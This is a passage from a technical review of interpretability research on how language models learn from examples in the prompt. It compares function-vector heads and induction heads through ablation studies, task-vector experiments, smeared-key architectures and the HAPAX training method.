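The antonym vector also cannot be a fixed step from one word to another. If adding v to "early" gave "late", adding v to "late" would have to give "early", so 2v would be zero and the two words would have the same representation. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors had almost no effect when added in the last layers. A vector that directly boosted certain words should still work there, so the vector probably triggers a computation in the layers that follow. The vector would then specify the task, and later MLP layers could retrieve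 the answer.

Translation shows more clearly that FV heads and concept induction heads have different roles. Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of Llama-2-7b's FV heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. The model then translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Moving the outputs of concept induction heads changed which word the model translated, but not the output language. The two groups overlap, however. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had by far the highest FV score.

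### Combining vectors

Todd and colleagues also tested whether they could build a vector for a new task from vectors for simpler ones. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first country, another is to copy the last, and a third is to give the capital of the first. If the vectors separate the choice of item from what the model does with it, then

capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

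The combined vector should make the model answer "Paris". The table shows the percentage of all queries the model answers correctly with this vector, with ten examples in the prompt, and with a vector extracted directly from prompts for the combined task.

| Task and model | Ten examples | Direct vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of last, GPT-J | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Capital of last, Llama 2 13B | 86 | 73 | 37 |
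| Capital of last, Llama 2 70B | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| Last word in French, GPT-J | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| Last word in French, Llama 2 13B | 75 | 32 | 12 |
| Last word in French, Llama 2 70B | 84 | 13 | 17 |

In GPT-J and the largest Llama 2, the combined vector performed better on capitals than ten examples. This is hard to explain unless the vectors have some internal structure. But the arithmetic failed for translation in all three models, and even the direct vector recovered little of the examples' performance on that task.

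### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reported a similar finding at about the same time. It suggested that the model compresses the examples into a vector, then applies that vector to the query. These steps are hard to separate in an ordinary run because the last position can read both the examples and the query throughout.

To separate them, they ran the model on a set of examples followed by an irrelevant query, such as "Plum →", and saved the hidden state at the arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's hidden state in that layer with the saved one. On 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples. Without examples or the saved state, accuracy was only 10–20%.

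Hendel and colleagues' task vector is the whole hidden state, including the output of the MLP layers, while a function vector contains only the outputs of selected heads. Hendel and colleagues also replaced the model's existing hidden state instead of adding to it. This probably matters, since Todd and colleagues got only 9.5% accuracy without examples when they added an average hidden state to GPT-J, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. The two groups used different tasks and scoring, so their results don't show which vector is better. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) compares the two methods and concludes that they extract similar representations.

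Inserting a vector can show that it causes the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. Hendel and colleagues came closer to testing that reliance by giving the model examples of one task and the vector for another. After examples of returning the last item of a list, LLaMA 7B did so 95% of the time. With the vector for "first item" inserted, it returned the first item 78% of the time, even though the examples still showed the last. Information from the examples was still available to the later layers, but the output mostly followed the vector. This suggests that by the middle layers, the prompt's last position already holds most of the task information the model will use.

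### Tasks that one vector fails to capture

Most of this evidence comes from easy tasks. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that researchers have mainly studied tasks that are obvious from the examples and have one-token answers. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that a function vector taken from a single colon token tends to capture only some of a task that combines unrelated parts.

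Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found a simple kind of task on which task vectors fail. With a task vector, Llama-7B can change a lowercase letter to uppercase with 91% accuracy, and an uppercase letter to lowercase with 99% accuracy. But when the model had to switch the case of whatever letter it was given, it was right only 55% of the time with a task vector, compared with 100% when the prompt contained ten examples. When it was wrong, it typically gave the right letter in the wrong case.

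They suggest that a task vector works like a single example made by blending the real ones. A single example such as "a → A" doesn't show what to do with "B". They showed that in a simplified transformer, one task vector can only implement a matrix of rank one, W = uvᵀ, which turns every input into a multiple of u. If W takes x to y and y to x, both must be multiples of u, so y = cx and x = cy. This means c² = 1, so y is either x or −x. The first case is copying, and the second would fit antonyms if opposites have roughly opposite vectors. These were the two exceptions: the task vector reached 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% for ten examples.

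This explanation is less certain than the failure itself, because a real model processes the vector through many nonlinear layers. Putting several vectors into the prompt helped only slightly, raising Llama-13B's accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% to 72.5% with four examples. Whether or not the explanation is correct, the model can do something with ten examples that one extracted vector does not reproduce, so a single vector can't fully explain few-shot learning.

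### Heads that work against the right answer

Researchers build function vectors from the heads with the highest FV scores, which leaves out heads whose scores are negative. Averaging scores over tasks can also hide a head that helps with one task and hinders another. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) kept heads with either positive or negative effects and studied them one task at a time.

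The tasks used pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule. In "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", for example, the label is A if the sum exceeds 7, so the answer is A. Wang first selected heads whose contribution depended on the labels in the examples. Wang then compared prompts with the same query but different rules, and measured how far each head moved the model towards the right label. Wang called heads that supported the right label writers and those that opposed it cancellers. Across two families of rules and three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting heads that appeared under both families twice.

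Zeroing the outputs of the canceller heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across all six combinations of model and rule family. In the smallest model, on one family, removing the writer heads shifted the log odds of the right label by −0.25, and removing the cancellers shifted them by +0.29. Removing both groups changed almost nothing, so a researcher who only ablated them together could have concluded that these heads did not matter.

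A head's role also depended on the task, so "canceller" describes what a head does in a particular task rather than a permanent type of head. One group of cancellers from the number rules supported correct answers on antonyms but still opposed them on capital cities.

However, these models could barely do the number tasks, with accuracy between 54.6% and 60.8% when there were only two possible labels. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with averages instead of zeros, accuracy rose on one of the rule families, although the name "writers" suggests it should fall. Wang also selected heads differently from Todd and colleagues and did not test how much the two selections overlap, so it is uncertain whether the heads that make up ordinary function vectors include many cancellers.

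### Where the task information comes from

Neither Todd and colleagues nor Hendel and colleagues explained how the model computes the vector from the examples. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced this computation on five tasks in Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google. They blocked the flow of information between chosen positions in the prompt by replacing what the model computed there with what it would compute from random words.

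Researchers first allowed information to flow only from each example's input to its own output, and from the outputs and the query to the last position. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capital cities and capital letters. When they also let information pass between examples, the model, given ten examples, recovered at least 90% of its accuracy on every task. Information passed between examples mostly in the lower layers, and higher layers then collected the results at the last position. Most FV heads belonged to this second stage.

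In the prompt about capitals, the position of "Athens" would therefore hold information about how Athens relates to Greece, and FV heads would carry that information to the final colon. The information they carried was about the task, not the particular words. The model did just as well when the researchers swapped in information from examples with other countries and their capitals, but it usually failed when those examples paired the countries with the wrong capitals.

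In the same experiments, Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the FV heads' stage is a form of induction, in which case the heads might attend most to examples that resemble the query. They replaced the heads' attention queries or keys with those from other valid prompts, and accuracy hardly changed. Similarity to the query therefore does not seem to matter on these five tasks, though it may matter on others, such as text classification, where Cho and colleagues had argued that it does.

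FV heads may still find the answers through a simpler kind of induction. Each answer in the prompt follows a separator, and the prompt ends with another, so an ordinary induction head would attend to the earlier answers, as FV heads do. In GPT-J, three of the ten heads with the highest FV scores had prefix-matching scores of 0.31 to 0.56, while others attended to the answers in few-shot prompts but did not show the induction pattern on random tokens. Bakalova and colleagues kept the separators in all their altered prompts, so they could not have detected this kind of matching. Researchers could test for it by changing what earlier heads record about the separator before each answer and checking whether the FV heads still attend to the answers.

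## Evidence from comparing the two kinds of head across model sizes

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with FV heads by removing each kind from the same 12 models and measuring the damage to few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference.

### How the comparison worked

Seven of the twelve models are from the Pythia family and have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Four are versions of GPT-2, and the last is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each model has between 48 and 1,200 attention heads.

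Yin and Steinhardt ranked each model's heads by induction score and by FV score. FV scores come from few-shot tasks, so testing on the same tasks would give FV heads an unfair advantage. They therefore randomly split 37 tasks into 26 for calculating FV scores and 11 for testing. They added eight new tasks to the test set, for a total of 19, and used 100 prompts per task. Each prompt had ten examples and a query. They measured token-loss difference on 10,000 passages of ordinary text.

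They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and compared the results with those from removing random heads. Their main method was mean ablation, but the findings held when they instead replaced a head's output with zeros or with the output of another random head.

### Few shared heads, but correlated scores

Yin and Steinhardt first compared the top 2% of heads in each ranking. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so a 5–15% overlap would be one to three heads. Two random groups of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average.

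The lack of overlap in seven of the 12 models is weaker evidence than it seems. Four of the 12 have fewer than 150 heads, so their top 2% contains only one to three heads. A single shared head would have given these models an overlap of at least a third, so all four must be among the seven with none.

The scores are also correlated. In most models, the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical top FV head would therefore rank about 50th to 100th by induction score, which is outside the top 20. But an experiment that removes the top 10% of induction heads would probably also remove many FV heads.

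### Exclusion ablation

To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt used exclusion ablation, which removes the top heads of one kind but spares any that are in the top 2% of the other. For example, they might set out to remove the 5% of heads with the highest induction scores, which is 51 heads in a model with 1,024.

1. They rank all the heads by FV score and protect the top 20.
2. They go down the induction ranking from the top, removing heads but skipping the protected ones.
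3. They stop when they have removed 51 heads.

If eight of the protected top 20 FV heads are among the first 59 heads in the induction ranking, the researchers remove only the other 51. To test FV heads, they remove the top-ranked FV heads and protect the top 20 induction heads.

The protection covers only the strongest heads. A head that ranks 30th on both lists is unprotected, so the researchers can remove it in both experiments. When they remove 20% of the heads, or about 205, the two sets of removed heads may still have many heads in common.

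### What happened to the two measures

When the two groups of heads were allowed to overlap, removing FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. The effects of removing FV heads and induction heads became more similar as more heads were removed, as we would expect if the larger groups shared more heads.

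The table summarises the results with exclusion.

| Model size | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | The two kinds matter about equally | Neither matters much more than random heads |
| About 350 million to 1 billion | FV heads matter more | Induction heads matter more |
| Above 1 billion | FV heads matter more, by a wider margin, and induction heads matter about as little as random heads | Induction heads matter more, by a narrower margin |

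In the larger models, few-shot accuracy therefore survived the loss of many induction heads as long as the top FV heads remained. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that when the removed induction heads included some that were also FV heads, most of the drop in accuracy came from losing those shared heads.

The result for the smallest model doesn't show that two well-developed mechanisms were equally important. The model's FV scores were very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for FV heads to have emerged. Exclusion also protects just one head of each kind, because the model has only 48 heads.

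The results for token-loss difference in the smallest models are also puzzling, because Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads clearly contributed to it in small models with MLP layers. The two studies used different models and methods. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time and kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed, while Yin and Steinhardt removed several at a time and let the rest of the model's activations change in response.

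### A repeat with three 3-billion-parameter models

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, ran similar exclusion ablations on three of their own models, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by copying layers during training. The third had 28 different layers and ran a block of eight of them twice, for an effective depth of 36.

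The few-shot test again covered 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, but it gave partial credit for answers that shared some words with the right one. To calculate token-loss difference, Kapl and colleagues averaged the loss over positions 40–60 and over positions 490–510 instead of using single positions.

In all three models, removing FV heads reduced the few-shot score more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced token-loss difference more. This is useful confirmation from another group, although Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once. They also largely followed Yin and Steinhardt's methods, so any bias in those methods would affect both studies.

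They also removed 9% of the heads, about 51 of the 576 in the ordinary model, and measured the increase in loss at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. Beyond the first few tokens, removing FV heads initially increased the loss more than removing induction heads did. The increase from removing FV heads then largely levelled off, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position and eventually became the larger of the two in the grown and looped models. In the ordinary model, removing FV heads still increased the loss more, even for late tokens.

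It may seem contradictory that induction heads mattered more for the ordinary model's token-loss difference when FV heads mattered more for its late predictions. These invented figures show how both can be true:

| Heads removed | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.90 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads | 3.00 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| FV heads | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |

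Here the model predicts the 500th token worst without its FV heads, but removing them raises the loss at both the 50th and 500th tokens by 0.30 nats, so the difference between the two losses stays the same. Removing the induction heads raises the loss less overall, but more at the 500th token than at the 50th.

A large effect on token-loss difference therefore doesn't mean that induction heads are the most important heads for predicting tokens late in a text.

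### Why the earlier ablations seemed to disagree

Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from earlier work mainly because of the choice of measure. This explains the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues quite well, because the 2022 hypothesis was mainly about token-loss difference, and induction heads do affect that measure more than FV heads in all but the smallest models. But the hypothesis proposed that induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference, and having a larger effect than FV heads is not enough to show that.

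Crosbie and Shutova also tested few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain the conflict with their results. They found that removing 1–3% of the heads, chosen by induction score, reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt's results are in the same direction when the top FV heads are not excluded from removal. The disagreement is about what happens when those heads are kept, which Crosbie and Shutova did not test.

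Overlap could account for the difference if a few heads that are both induction heads and FV heads caused most of the accuracy loss in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments. This is plausible but unconfirmed, since Yin and Steinhardt tested Llama 2, while Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama 3 and InternLM2. Repeating the letter-repetition and word-pair experiments while leaving the top FV heads intact would settle the question. Overlap would explain the difference if accuracy then fell no more than it does when random heads are removed. If accuracy still fell sharply, the choice of task would probably matter more.

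The tasks certainly differ. Crosbie and Shutova's models mostly had to choose between labels that appeared in the prompt, while Yin and Steinhardt class most of their tasks as abstractive. Of the 19 test tasks that Kapl and colleagues list, 16 are in the abstractive category, including translating English to German and naming the instrument a musician plays. We would expect induction heads to contribute less to such tasks. But the category also includes sorting news stories by topic, where the right label will usually appear in the ten examples.

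Removing induction heads can even help on some tasks and hurt on others, and an average over many tasks can hide this. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing three induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B improved its ten-shot performance on tasks about surface patterns, such as repetition.

### Recognising the labels and learning the mapping

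Part of the explanation may be that classifying text from examples involves two separate problems. The model has to recognise which labels are possible and learn which texts go with which label. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) looked for heads that contribute to each, using seven classification datasets, eight examples per prompt and six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

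A model calculates each label's logit using a vector for that label. Let a be a head's output at the last token, and let Pa be the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors. The two scores are

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = average of a · (w_right − w_wrong) / ‖Pa‖

where w_right is the vector for the right label, w_wrong is the vector for a wrong one, and the average is over all the wrong labels. The recognition score is high if the output is largely about the labels. The learning score is high if the output favours the right label over the others.

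For example, suppose the right label's vector is (1, 0, 0) and the only wrong label's vector is (0, 1, 0). A head that outputs (2, 2, 0) has a recognition score of 2.8 and a learning score of zero, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that outputs (1, −1, 3) has a recognition score of 1.4 and a learning score of 1.4, the highest learning score possible in this example.

Yang, Cho and Inoue removed the top 3% of each kind of head from Llama-3-8B. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. The researchers concluded that induction heads help mainly by making the model recognise the set of labels.

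This could explain much of the disagreement. Copying earlier labels is a good way to identify "Foo" and "Bar" as the possible answers, but it helps little with translating a new word into German. This explanation fits Crosbie and Shutova's finding that induction heads mattered most when the labels were arbitrary.

Some of the evidence fits less well. When Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 3% of induction heads from a Llama model, it scored about as well on letter repetition as it would have by guessing between the two labels. A model that no longer recognised the labels should do worse than that, unless the scoring considered only those two labels. The result looks more like a failure to learn the mapping from inputs to labels.

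Yang, Cho and Inoue also identified induction heads differently. They chose heads that attended from the final colon to earlier labels in the classification prompts, instead of using random tokens. FV heads attend to earlier answers too, so this group may include many heads that Yin and Steinhardt would count as FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap between the two kinds of head and only a correlation between the scores, although Yang, Cho and Inoue cite them as having found a strong overlap.

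Their recognition heads also seem to depend on the particular labels. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1, removing the heads they had found with the original labels had little effect. A head that can copy any token should be useful with any labels. So although the distinction between recognising labels and learning the mapping helps us understand the tasks, the experiments don't establish that heads which copy random tokens are responsible for the recognition.

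### How fair the comparison is

Yin and Steinhardt selected FV heads by their effect on few-shot tasks, and induction heads by their attention to random tokens. This gives FV heads an advantage when both are tested on few-shot tasks. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it, because four of the eight new test tasks are variations on tasks in the original set. For example, one test task is translating from French to English, and the original set includes English to French.

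How the heads were selected may also help explain the results for token-loss difference. Each kind of head did best on the measure most like the test used to select it. Repeated names and phrases become more common as a text goes on, so copying heads should contribute more at the 500th token than at the 50th.

A fairer comparison would choose both kinds of head by their effects. For induction heads, researchers could, for example, disrupt the repetition in a text, restore one head's output at a time, and select the heads that best recovered the model's ability to copy. But the selection method can't easily explain why removing induction heads from the larger models did about as little harm as removing random heads. If induction heads were central to few-shot learning, removing them should do more harm than that, even if the selection method favored FV heads.

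One possible reply is that exclusion spares the most useful induction heads. A head that finds the earlier answers by induction and uses them to build a function vector would rank highly on both lists, so it would be left in place when the researchers remove induction heads. The induction heads they do remove might then be the ones that only copy literally. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the shared heads' contribution to their role as FV heads, but their ablations can't show which function mattered. Blocking only the induction pattern in the shared heads would be a better test.

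This reply has limits. In the seven models where the two groups shared no heads, exclusion made no difference until the researchers removed more than 2% of the heads. Removing FV heads also did serious harm even when the researchers left the top induction heads in place. Much of what FV heads do therefore doesn't depend on the heads that are best at induction.

Some induction heads may also improve few-shot performance while others hurt it. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score doesn't measure copying, so their induction heads may include some that make the right token less likely. Removing induction heads could therefore have a small effect because opposing contributions partly offset each other, like those of Wang's writers and cancellers, but Yin and Steinhardt's results don't show whether this happens.

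The finding about FV heads has a separate weakness, because Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy after ablation only with ten examples in the prompt. Kapl and colleagues found that losing FV heads makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text from early on, so part of the fall in few-shot accuracy may come from general damage. A comparison with zero-shot accuracy, like the one Crosbie and Shutova made, would help separate this damage from a loss of in-context learning. However, models answer few abstractive queries correctly without examples, so researchers would also need to check whether the model can still recall the answers when given an instruction instead of examples.

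### Whether the trend continues in larger models

Yin and Steinhardt expected FV scores to show the same trend as their ablations, but found no clear relationship between these scores and model size. The Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters had the highest FV scores, while Llama 2, one of the largest models, had very low ones. Induction scores were similar across sizes.

This doesn't contradict the ablations, because an FV score measures the effect of one head at a time. If a larger model spreads a task representation over more heads, each head could have a low score even though removing the whole group would severely hurt performance. Still, only the ablations provide evidence for the trend. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that FV scores may depend more on the size of each head's vectors relative to the model than on the model's size. The two Pythia models with the highest scores have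 heads with 256 and 128 dimensions, compared with 64 to 80 in other models of similar size.

The gap in accuracy could also widen partly because larger models have more accuracy to lose. A model that answers 20% of queries correctly can lose at most 20 percentage points, while one that answers 70% correctly can lose 70. This would make FV heads look more important in larger models even if they always accounted for the same share of accuracy. It would not explain why the effect of removing induction heads falls to about that of removing random heads.

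Backup heads might explain that part. In Wang's copying experiments, removing the five strongest induction heads had the smallest effects in GPT-2 medium and large, possibly because other heads took over. But Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of the heads, which should include many of the backups. Removing induction heads also still changed token-loss difference in the larger models, so the backups can't have replaced them completely.

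Some important heads may belong to neither group. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines sums in which every example's answer is one too high, so the model must learn to add one. It identifies heads that write this extra step into the vector at the equals sign, using a mechanism that resembles induction, and none of them are FV heads. The same groups of heads appeared in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, though some were less distinct in Mistral. If many tasks use heads like these, comparing only induction heads and FV heads will miss part of how models learn from examples.

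The direct comparisons by Yin and Steinhardt and by Kapl and colleagues stop at 7 billion parameters. Yang, Cho and Inoue tested models with up to 34 billion, but their method of choosing induction heads makes the results hard to compare. At 70 billion, Yang, Campbell and colleagues found that the heads most important for ABA rules had high FV scores and mostly low prefix-matching scores. This fits the trend but covers only one kind of task. The best models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these, and it is uncertain whether FV heads are still the main source of their few-shot accuracy.

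## Evidence from changing how models are built or trained

Removing heads from a trained model shows what the model relies on, but not how it came to work that way. To find that out, researchers have to change the model before or during training. In an early experiment of this kind, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture in 2022 to make induction heads easier to form.

### The smeared-key experiment

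In an ordinary induction circuit, a previous-token head supplies the information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues built this information into the keys directly. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. When s = 1, it is an ordinary attention head, and when s = 0, its key at each position comes entirely from the previous token. The queries, the values and the first token's key don't change.

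In the text "red fox saw a red", again with a start token before it, suppose the head's query at the second "red" scores 5 against an unmixed key for "red" and 0 against any other. With s = 0.1, nine tenths of the mixed key at "fox" comes from the key for "red", so it scores 4.5, while the two positions of "red" score only 0.5 each. After the softmax, about 93% of the attention goes to "fox". Because the values are unmixed, the head then copies "fox", so one layer is enough for a task that would otherwise take two.

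If induction heads cause the jump in token-loss difference, smeared keys should produce the jump in a one-layer model and might make it come earlier in deeper models. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues found that the jump appeared in the one-layer model with smeared keys, although it never appears in ordinary one-layer models. In the two-layer model with smeared keys, it came earlier than usual.

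The smeared-key experiment is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed the architecture and the effect followed. It also counts against the idea that the jump comes from learning to combine heads across layers in general, since a one-layer model can't do that. But smeared keys help with any attention that depends on two neighbouring tokens, not just induction.

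Olsson and colleagues rated the smeared-key experiment as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. The change makes less difference to deeper models, which can form induction heads without it, and they presented results only for smeared-key models with one and two layers. The experiment suggests that induction is enough to produce the jump in in-context learning, but not that larger models rely on induction alone.

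In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) later tried a similar change in much larger models. Their attention heads mix values as well as keys with those of the previous position. On artificial sequences, one layer with this change learned induction faster than two ordinary layers did. They also trained language models with 2.9 and 19 billion parameters, and reported better performance or faster learning. Easier induction therefore seems useful in large models, but better performance doesn't show how a model learns from its prompt.

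### From induction heads to FV heads

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, points out that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that stage, not that forming the head caused in-context learning to develop. A finished model might also no longer need heads that were essential earlier, so an ablation that has no effect does not show that the head was unimportant during training.

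Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps (2.1 billion tokens), and FV heads after about 16,000 steps (34 billion tokens). Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while FV scores rose gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as the induction scores, but kept improving long afterwards.

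This pattern fits the idea that induction heads provide a model's first few-shot ability and FV heads then improve on it. But FV scores might understate what FV heads do early in training, because the scores depend on the rest of the model. If a model has not yet learned that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, even a head that represents the task perfectly can't make it answer "Cairo".

Many of the final FV heads had started out with high induction scores, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. As training went on, their induction scores fell and their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the other direction, as the heads that ended up as induction heads had low FV scores throughout. Induction develops much earlier in training, so there was little opportunity for FV heads to turn into induction heads.

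They offer two conjectures about what is going on:

- **Precursor:** induction heads are an early version of FV heads. The model learns the simpler mechanism first and later replaces it in some heads with one that works better for few-shot tasks.
- **Mixed function:** FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. Their induction scores fall because their attention comes to serve several purposes, even though they still do some induction.

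The precursor conjecture explains the one-way change and why FV heads appear later in training and in deeper layers. It also fits the small effect of removing induction heads from finished models, but it doesn't explain why some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training. The mixed-function conjecture explains why the two scores are correlated, but it fits the ablations poorly. Removing FV heads that lack high induction scores greatly reduces few-shot accuracy, which would be odd if that accuracy depended on the combination with induction.

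Even if the precursor conjecture is right about many heads, induction might not be a necessary stage. Training may adapt induction heads because they already attend to the answers in a few-shot prompt, and it might have adapted other heads if there had been no induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

### Training a model not to copy

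Induction heads are difficult to remove. Şahin and colleagues tried resetting the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, but a 160-million-parameter model then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they penalised the induction attention pattern, the model still learned to copy, by attending one token further along.

They had more success with changing what the training rewarded. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss if that token completes a pair that has already occurred in the passage. Position j is left out if, for some earlier position i,

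(xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) = (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

In "the cat sat and the cat ran", this method leaves the second "cat" out of the training loss because "the cat" has already occurred. The second "the" and "ran" still count, and the model still reads the whole text.

Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models from the same starting weights, using the settings of the Pythia models. One was trained normally and the other with HAPAX, which left out 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens (31.7%).

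HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also gives the model a reason to avoid it. Training leaves out any token that correctly repeats what followed the current token earlier in the passage, so wherever a token still counts, predicting such a repeat is wrong. In the HAPAX model, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the repeated token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

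The method greatly weakened induction. The HAPAX model's accuracy at completing a repeated sequence of 25 random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its heads had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head emerged gradually instead of suddenly. The HAPAX model was also worse on 23 of the 24 extractive tasks where the difference was statistically significant. For example, its accuracy at picking the first of three words was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

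To check that which tokens were left out mattered, not just how many, Şahin and colleagues trained another model that left out the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model completed 93.5% of the repeated random sequences, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. They stopped the control run at that point, so it can't show how losing a third of the training signal affects few-shot accuracy later in training. We expect such a loss to lower accuracy, though, which would make it harder for HAPAX to match ordinary training.

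### Few-shot learning without the phase change

HAPAX had little effect on average accuracy across 34 abstractive tasks. With five examples in the prompt, the HAPAX model answered 19.5% of queries correctly, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model.

Some of these tasks have very few possible answers (naming a musician's instrument has only four), so the correct answer often appears among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

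| Type of task (number of tasks) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering questions about longer texts (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
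| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Each comparison favours one model. The ordinary model benefits from copying when the answer can appear among the examples, and HAPAX benefits from avoiding all the earlier answers when it never appears there. The most informative rows are translation and word forms and meanings, where excluding the answer hardly changes the scores. The HAPAX model did somewhat better on both. It may still have benefited from avoiding the examples' wrong answers, but there is no sign that losing most of its strong induction heads harmed it on these tasks.

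HAPAX also did not delay few-shot learning. When the researchers excluded the answer from the examples, both models started to improve at about the same point in training. In two further pairs of runs, accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose in both models together. The ordinary models had gone through their jump in token-loss difference well before then, with a peak at step 1,600. If that transition were a necessary first step towards abstractive few-shot learning, the HAPAX models should have started improving later than the ordinary ones.

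Function vector (FV) heads still developed under HAPAX, and removing them still reduced few-shot accuracy. The main heads that fully trained models use for few-shot tasks can therefore form without the usual sudden increase in induction heads.

Şahin and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2.8-billion-parameter models. Accuracy was 25.2% with HAPAX and 23.0% without it. When the examples excluded the answer, it was 30.3% with HAPAX and 18.4% without it. This supports the main result, but the larger gap is not good evidence that HAPAX improves few-shot learning, because the HAPAX model seems to have been avoiding labels it had already seen. The sentiment task has two labels, so when the examples exclude the right one, all five show the wrong one. The HAPAX model scored 86.7% on these prompts and only 28.8% on ordinary ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the labels.

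### What token-loss difference was measuring

The effect on token-loss difference was much larger. In the two further pairs of runs, the difference reached 0.45 nats in the ordinary models and then settled at 0.42. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning these models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. This makes sense if later tokens are more often repeats and the models have learned to avoid repeating.

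Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the measure using only passages in which inductive copying correctly predicted neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden jump disappeared from the ordinary model's curve, and the two models no longer differed significantly.

These results support part of the 2022 hypothesis, since they suggest that the jump in token-loss difference comes mainly from learning to copy repeated text. The model is also far larger than those in which Olsson and colleagues could test this by ablation. But HAPAX doesn't reward the model for predicting repeated tokens, whatever mechanism it uses, so the results are stronger evidence that the jump depends on repeated text than that it depends on induction heads in particular. They also show that a model can do few-shot learning with a token-loss difference of zero or less, which makes the measure a poor guide to abstractive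 tasks.

### How far the HAPAX result goes

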